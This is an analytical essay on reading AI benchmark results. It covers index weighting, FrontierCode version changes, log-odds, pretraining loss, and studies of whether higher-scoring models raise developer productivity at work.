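Even two tests of similar work can have this effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only 10 rating points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA but 124 behind on AA-Briefcase. If each test had a weight of 15% and their ratings were converted the same way, replacing the first with the second would lower Kimi's score relative to Opus 5.5 by almost 0.9 index points, nearly as much as the one point that separates Opus 5.5 from Gemini 4 Carbon.

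The ECI's rankings also depend on which benchmarks it includes. If Epoch AI added several mathematics benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra's overall lead over Fable 5.1 would probably grow, while adding software benchmarks could put Fable 5.1 ahead.

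## What a gain between model generations shows

A newer model can beat its predecessor on an unchanged test for at least six reasons. In launch announcements, companies usually credit the first one in this table.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Broader ability | The model also improves on unrelated and newly written tests | The gain is confined to one type of task |
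| Training on similar tasks | The gain shrinks on equally hard tasks of another kind | The gain is just as large on those tasks |
| Leaked answers | The gain disappears on tasks written after the model's training | The gain survives on those tasks |
| A better harness | The old model improves as much in the new harness | Both models ran in the same harness with the same prompts |
| More computing per task | The gap closes when both models have the same budget | The new model leads at equal cost |
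| Chance | The gap shrinks or reverses in reruns | Reruns give about the same gap |

Several of these causes can act at once. On the 100-task set of FrontierCode 1.1, OpenAI reported 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote to its score, Astra had extra instructions, similar to those in Codex, to follow the project's conventions, avoid unrelated clean-up and write "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says it did not optimise these instructions for the test, but FrontierCode's graders check for the same qualities. Some of the 5.8-point gain may therefore come from the instructions, and running GPT-5.6 Sol with them would show how much.

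Training a model on tasks similar to those in a benchmark is legitimate, and OpenAI discloses that Astra had "targeted training for professional environments". Its score on AutomationBench rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. A company may benefit from all of that gain if it wants to automate the same kind of office work, but may see little of it if its work is different.

A model can also be better because it is bigger, and a bigger model uses more computation for every word. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos, which beat the previous trend, cost about five times as much and might be about five times as large. A company can't repeat such a jump in size with every release.

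A small gain is more likely to be due to chance than a large one. From December 2025 to June 2026, five models in a row set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rising from 155.1 to 162.5. Epoch AI's margin of error for each record overlaps with the margin for the previous record, so any single step could be noise. But the first and last margins don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

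### Eight models on two versions of FrontierCode

When Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, it published scores for eight models on both the old and new versions, with each model at its best reasoning effort. The last column here is the new score divided by the old one.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Share of old score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
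| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

The top six models on version 1.1 scored within 7.6 points of each other, but the same six span 21.6 points on version 2.0. The wider spread may show that some developers had fitted their models to the older test or to tasks like it. Cognition interprets it to mean that the new version separates models better.

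Cognition's explanation matches the results for most of the models. Leaving out SWE-2, a straight line through the other seven models' results predicts each new score to within two points. On that line, a one-point difference between models on the old version corresponds to a difference of about 2.6 points on the new one. If fitting to the old version were the main cause of the falls, they should be irregular, because developers train their models differently.

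SWE-2, Cognition's own model, is the exception. It scored 23.9%, while the line predicts about 34%. Because Cognition also built the old test, the model could easily have become fitted to that kind of task. But SWE-2 was also weak on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so it may be a cheap model that handles medium-sized tasks well and hard ones badly. New tasks written to the standard and size of version 1.1 would help show which explanation is right. If SWE-2 scored about 50% on them, its old score was sound, but a score of 40% would mean it was probably fitted.

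The new version's extra blocking criteria alone don't explain the wider spread. Suppose each score is a pass rate and the blocking criteria are independent and equally difficult. Adding 43% more of them would then lower a score of 54.6% to about 42% and one of 47.0% to about 34%, leaving the gap at about eight points. The models must differ more on the new criteria and the larger tasks than they did on the old ones.

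Some of those criteria test a partly different skill. Cognition contrasts FrontierCode with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that asks for a faster version of a program for comparing networks. Its prompt lists the tested cases and requires the new program to be at least 5,000 times as fast. According to Cognition, models have become very good at following such specifications, but FrontierCode leaves more for them to infer. Grok 4.7's 47.6% could therefore be genuine despite its fall to 28.6%. The model may be good at following explicit instructions but much weaker at inferring what a prompt leaves out.

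### Equal gains in points are not equal gains in ability

Two models might each gain ten percentage points, one rising from 50% to 60% and the other from 85% to 95%. Out of 100 tasks, the first model would fail 40 instead of 50, a reduction of one fifth, and the second would fail 5 instead of 15, a reduction of two thirds. Someone who had to correct every failure would notice the second gain much more.

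Researchers often compare such gains in log-odds, the scale behind both METR's curve and Epoch AI's index:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the success rate.

| Rise | Share of failures removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 20% | 0.41 |
| 85% to 95% | 67% | 1.21 |
| 5% to 15% | 11% | 1.21 |

In log-odds, the rise from 85% to 95% is three times as large as the rise from 50% to 60%. The last row shows that the two measures can give different results. Going from 5% to 15% removes a small share of the failures but triples the successes, and in log-odds it equals the rise from 85% to 95%.

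If the new version of FrontierCode differed from the old one only in difficulty, the formula behind Epoch AI's index would predict the same loss in log-odds for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 0.37 and SWE-2 lost 1.16, so lower percentages alone don't explain the wider spread.

Log-odds are still a convention. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no measure like temperature, where one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat, so whether a model is a "big leap" or a "small increment" depends partly on the choice of scale. That seems right, but many useful comparisons don't depend on the scale. For example, a model that fails a third as often as another on the same tasks is better at those tasks.

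A score of 100% has infinite log-odds, so a program that uses log-odds has to treat a perfect score as slightly lower. Counting it as 99% gives log-odds of 4.6 and counting it as 99.9% gives 6.9, a difference larger than the rise from 50% to 90%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies this problem in Epoch AI's index.

### GPT-6 Astra: up on one office test, down on another

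In OpenAI's September launch table, GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol in every row that gives a score for both. Artificial Analysis tested the same two models and found both gains and losses.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | About 80 rating points higher |
| GDPval-AA v2 | About 80 rating points lower |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6 points higher |
| Wrong guesses instead of admitting ignorance (AA-Omniscience) | 51%, down from 92% |
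| Customer support, scientific Python, long documents | 2–3 points lower on each |
| General index | Level at 61 |
| Coding Agent Index | 67, up from 65, with a third of the tokens |
| Price per token | 2.5 times as high |
| Cost per task, coding | About the same |
| Cost per task, general index | 75% higher |

Astra would therefore win about 61% of its comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase and about 39% on GDPval-AA. Both tests use AI judges to grade office work, so the opposite results need an explanation.

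Presentation may partly explain Astra's losses on GDPval-AA. On AA-Briefcase, Astra improved on the checklist and in analytical quality but got worse at presentation, where GPT-5.6 Sol still led all models. GDPval-AA's judges give only an overall preference, so a plainer report can lose even if its analysis is better. OpenAI also says it trained Astra to leave out information the work doesn't need, and judges who like long reports might penalise that. To test this, Artificial Analysis could have experts judge the pairs Astra lost, or give both models' work the same layout and run the judges again.

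Whether Astra is better than the older model depends on the work. A consultant who needs sound conclusions from thousands of files has good reason to prefer Astra, while one who mainly needs attractive slides might keep the older model. A programmer pays about the same per task for a slightly higher score. Someone whose work resembles the general index as a whole pays 75% more for no measured improvement. The index doesn't show these differences because the gains and losses cancel out, so the score stayed at 61.

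OpenAI's launch table included the general index, where Astra led by 61.2 to 60.9, but not GDPval-AA. Readers who saw only that table would not have known that Astra had got worse on any test.

### Do gains carry over to other work?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, at least when the comparison includes both weak and strong models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relies on this to place many models and tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looks at four measures of ability and finds strong evidence of faster progress on three, a pattern that a trick that worked on only one benchmark could not produce. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

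Scores on different tests agree less closely among the leading models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% on DeepSWE, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 74.1%, but only 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Across the six models in OpenAI's launch table, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a correlation of about −0.3 with DeepSWE and about 0.9 with FrontierCode 1.1. With only six models, one unusual result can change either correlation a lot. The DeepSWE scores also lie within seven points of each other, so there is little real difference for another test to confirm.

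New tasks provide a more direct check. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but models could have seen old vulnerabilities in training. OpenAI therefore built another version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Astra was still clearly better, with odds of success about eleven times as high. Its score was much lower than on the original version, either because exposure to old vulnerabilities had inflated the original score or because the recent ones are harder. A launch table with only the original scores would have ranked the two models correctly but given a misleading impression of how good Astra was.

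The tests that show the largest gains are also ones that a program can grade. Laboratories train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the result. Newsroom America reports that this method has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. Agreement among ten automatically graded tests is therefore weaker evidence about judgment than it seems.

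In November, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score of 57 on the current general index at about 15% of the cost per task. A bigger budget therefore can't explain how the cheaper model reached that score. Most of the saving comes from its list price, which is a fifth of Astra's and partly reflects what the company chooses to charge. Models with the same total score can also have different strengths, as the comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

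### How Anthropic reads its own gains

Laboratories can also look at pretraining loss, which involves no tasks. It is the error a model makes when it predicts text it hasn't seen, measured before reinforcement learning teaches it to code or act as an assistant. A lower loss means better prediction, and neither a better harness nor more time to think can change it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026. The post responded to an OpenAI proposal to use loss to help set limits on how fast laboratories advance, and it compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post. The OpenAI and Anthropic losses aren't comparable because each company measures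 loss on its own data.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan treats loss as a guide to the least a model can do, because later training can add a great deal of capability.

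Two successive Claude releases made similar gains on the index, apparently for different reasons that can't be seen from the index scores alone. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points above Fable 5 with hardly any change in loss, so most of that gain probably came from later training. Fable 5.2 added another 4.8 points, and its loss fell by more than five times as much, which suggests that a better underlying model contributed.

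A gain from later training can be broad. Reasoning models such as o3 improved on many kinds of test, though they also use more computing power for each answer. But such a gain needs more checking on unfamiliar tasks, because the training may have resembled the tests.

Loss is also an imperfect measure of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. According to 机器之心, the capability index has not accelerated as much. OpenAI measures the loss on a sample of its own code, so training on more similar code could lower it without making the model much better at anything else.

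The possibility that models are tuned to benchmarks also affects estimates of how fast a whole company is improving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Including other labs' models lowers the figure to 1.4 times, according to a summary by Globaia. METR sees two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic may have been behind in 2025 and then caught up, in which case the lower figure is closer to the truth. Or the other labs' earlier models may have been more closely tuned to the benchmarks, which would make their later progress look too slow.

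### Reading a launch table

These five checks need only published figures. The example uses Artificial Analysis' results for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, two models OpenAI released in November 2026.

1. **Match the versions.** GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the general index in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 in November. That looks like a gain of one point, but the index had changed in between. On the November version the older model scores 57, so the gain is five points.

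2. **Match the settings.** For the Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis ran the models in Codex at maximum effort, so a change of harness or effort level is unlikely to explain the differences. Safeguards matter too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives a 100% rate of switching to a weaker model on one test, ProgramBench, where a score would reveal little about Fable 5 itself.

3. **Look for scores that didn't rise.** GPT-6.2 Astra was level with GPT-6 Astra on the coding index, and GPT-6.2 Sol was three points below GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol's score fell by 14 points on SWE-Atlas-QnA, the test of explaining existing code, because it left out key facts more often. That test is a third of the index, so the fall alone would cost almost five points. Sol must have gained about five points in total on the other two tests.

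4. **Compare the gap with chance.** On 124 questions, 14 points is about 17 questions, too many to put down to ordinary variation between runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's two-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon on the general index is much less secure. Two laboratories can even publish different scores for the same model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI's September table gives Claude Fable 5 21.4%, while Anthropic's gives it 24.7%, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points, according to Vellum.

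5. **Compare the price and the type of work.** GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI isn't charging a higher rate for the gain. Its strongest results are in science and factual knowledge. More than half of the general index relies on private tasks or answers, which makes leaked answers an unlikely main cause.

These results give scientists a good reason to try GPT-6.2 Astra. Programmers who already use GPT-6 Astra in Codex can expect a lower price per token but no clear improvement in the code. After the release, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly concluded in *AI #197* (2026) that the model was intelligent enough but had become less useful in many ways. Teams that rely on GPT-6.1 Sol to explain unfamiliar code should compare the old and new versions on their own repositories before switching.

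## Whether benchmark scores match results at work

Employers care about finished work, and several studies now measure how much more of it people produce with AI. Most compare working with AI to working without it, and only a few test whether a model with a higher benchmark score gets more done than one with a lower score.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task had an equal chance of being assigned to allow or forbid AI. When allowed AI, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

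The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Because the study had so few developers, the true slowdown could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Even afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The developers were probably slower with AI partly because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, they already knew the code well, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues note that people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code might well have been faster with AI. The models are also long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is now a historical result. The gap between the developers' perceived and actual speed still matters because many later claims about productivity rest on self-reports.

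### Developers who won't work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20 hours. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

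Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers only six tasks and finds a saving of 8%. The first trial had some of this problem too. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* describes its author holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

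METR thinks that the new estimates are probably too low and that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say how much more.

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but depend on people's impressions. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard their project doesn't really need. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

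### A company that ordered its output doubled

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

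To separate AI's effect from other causes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew with further use, reaching about 1.5 times the earlier level by April 2026.

That leaves a further factor of about 1.4 that affected all developers at once. It could have come from better models, automated code review or something unrelated to AI, and the study's design doesn't make it possible to separate these causes. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

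Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but this may be partly because productive developers find more uses for AI. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that builds up over time.

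The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But larger pull requests are weaker evidence of more work than they seem, since AI can write wordier code. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The low rate of reversals is also only mildly reassuring. A reversal happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the whole change, and people were looking less closely. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%.

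### From lines of code to released software

A pull request is only a step toward released software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from single lines of code to published releases. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool.

The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who never did but was similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Using the earlier year avoids comparing adopters with people who were secretly using AI too, but any other change on GitHub between the two years could look like an effect of AI. As a check, the researchers ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. GitHub Pro subscribers showed no lasting gain in commits (saved sets of changes). People who adopted Docker, which packages software to run on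 different machines, gained 23%, far less than the 109% for AI agents that work under a developer's supervision.

The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete tools suggest code as the developer types.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted by the model below | Supervised agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | – | 741% |
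| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The study's headline figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, are sums of gains measured in different groups of developers. For commits, autocomplete contributes 36%, supervised agents 109% and agents that work alone 34%. The release figures cover far fewer people because the comparison includes only developers who had published releases before adopting the tool.

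Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of bottlenecks. Each stage combines what the previous stage produced with further effort, such as reviewing and testing. If output from the previous stage grows by a factor A and the effort at this stage stays the same, then

growth at this stage = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

The values θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3 fit the autocomplete results best. The negative ρ means that extra code is a poor substitute for the effort needed to review and release it. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the predicted multiplier for files changed is (0.75 × 3.28^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3), or about 1.54. Feeding each result into the next stage gives the other predictions in the table.

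With these values, the model predicts that even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised them by 20%, which fits the researchers' view that agents also help at later stages. But the model has two adjustable numbers and only five results to match, so a good fit doesn't prove that human effort is the bottleneck. The gains would also look largest at the first stage if agents wrote wordier code.

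People don't necessarily use more software when more is released. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and neither did downloads of new apps on Google Play. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good ones may be going unnoticed, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

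### Does a higher-scoring model get more work done?

The most direct test became possible in June 2026, when a US export-control order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared the pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension with those of 8,908 developers who never used Fable 5. It also followed 1,208 developers through five ordinary model upgrades.

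| Outcome | Estimated change with the newer model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within 7 days, access to Fable 5 | +1.4 points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Merged within 7 days, five upgrades | −0.9 points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Pull requests merged per week, six upgrades | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |

None of these changes is statistically significant, although the newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. The share of pull requests that failed an automatic check hardly changed.

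The merge rate is a weak measure because it had almost no room to rise. Before the upgrades, developers were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests merged within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% of their own, so a merge mostly shows that the developer was satisfied. The weekly count has no upper limit, but its interval allows for a gain of up to 10%, which many companies would pay for. It also covers only the week before and the week after each upgrade, which is too short a time for people to take on more ambitious work. Hua's title therefore overstates the results, which rule out a large immediate gain but not a modest or slow one.

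Other studies disagree about whether better models help. Demirer and colleagues found that, among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 came out. A separate study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after that release or two others. But they compared AI users with colleagues in the same month, so they would miss any improvement that reached everyone. By then, few developers were still working without AI.

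Evidence from other professions is more limited. Hua cites an experiment by Merali on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which each year of model progress cut the time taken by about 8%. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) generated benchmarks for individual occupations and found an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations. That correlation is fairly strong, but it relates two sets of test scores rather than test scores and results at work.

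A better study would randomly give developers either the newest model or the one before it, without telling them which. Few people would refuse to take part, since nobody would have to work without AI. Researchers could measure how long the work took, have independent reviewers judge it, and record any repairs it needed months later.

### Why a benchmark gain may not carry over

Suppose coding takes half of a team's week and agents make it five times as fast. The same work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 weeks, so the team can do 1.67 times as much. Even instant coding would only double its output. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, similarly says that a large rise in code at AI companies need not bring an equal rise in research.

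Review takes up part of the remaining time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same developers' other pull requests of similar size. Reviewers may also reject code that passes a benchmark's tests, as METR's maintainers did with many patches.

At work, someone also has to decide what to build and agree on it with colleagues, while a benchmark task already specifies it. Hua cites a survey of Anthropic's engineers and researchers in which more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to AI. If people mainly give agents simple, clearly described tasks, an older model may already handle them, and a newer model's success on harder tasks won't affect their output.

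Benchmarks also stop when the tests pass, but a company may have to maintain the code for years. He and colleagues found much smaller gains in repositories created before 2022 (12%, not statistically significant) than in newer ones (44%), though the newer ones also used more modern technology. Earlier research on maintenance is mixed. Some of the studies they cite link AI to more complex code, but a controlled experiment found that code written with AI's help was no harder for other developers to extend.

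### Why benchmarks may understate a model's value

At work, unlike on a benchmark, people choose which tasks to give an agent. Suppose an agent always solves 60% of a team's tasks and always fails the rest. It would score 60% on a benchmark of those tasks, but a developer who has learned which ones it can solve could give it only those and see it succeed nearly 100% of the time. This selection may be one reason the developers in Hua's study merged almost everything, including work by models that fail many benchmark tasks.

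People can also correct an agent halfway through or ask it to try again. In a survey by Epoch AI, workers used 66% of AI outputs with at most minor revisions, but only 6% unchanged. Many of that 66% might have failed an all-or-nothing test. However, retrying takes little time only if the output can be checked quickly, and in OpenAI's GDPval estimates, an expert's review took far longer than the model's work.

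AI can also let people do work they would not have done before. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised managers' pull request output by about 86%, the largest gain of any group. Many of those managers had written little code before. A benchmark that compares an agent with a skilled programmer doesn't measure how useful the agent is to someone who would otherwise have written no code.
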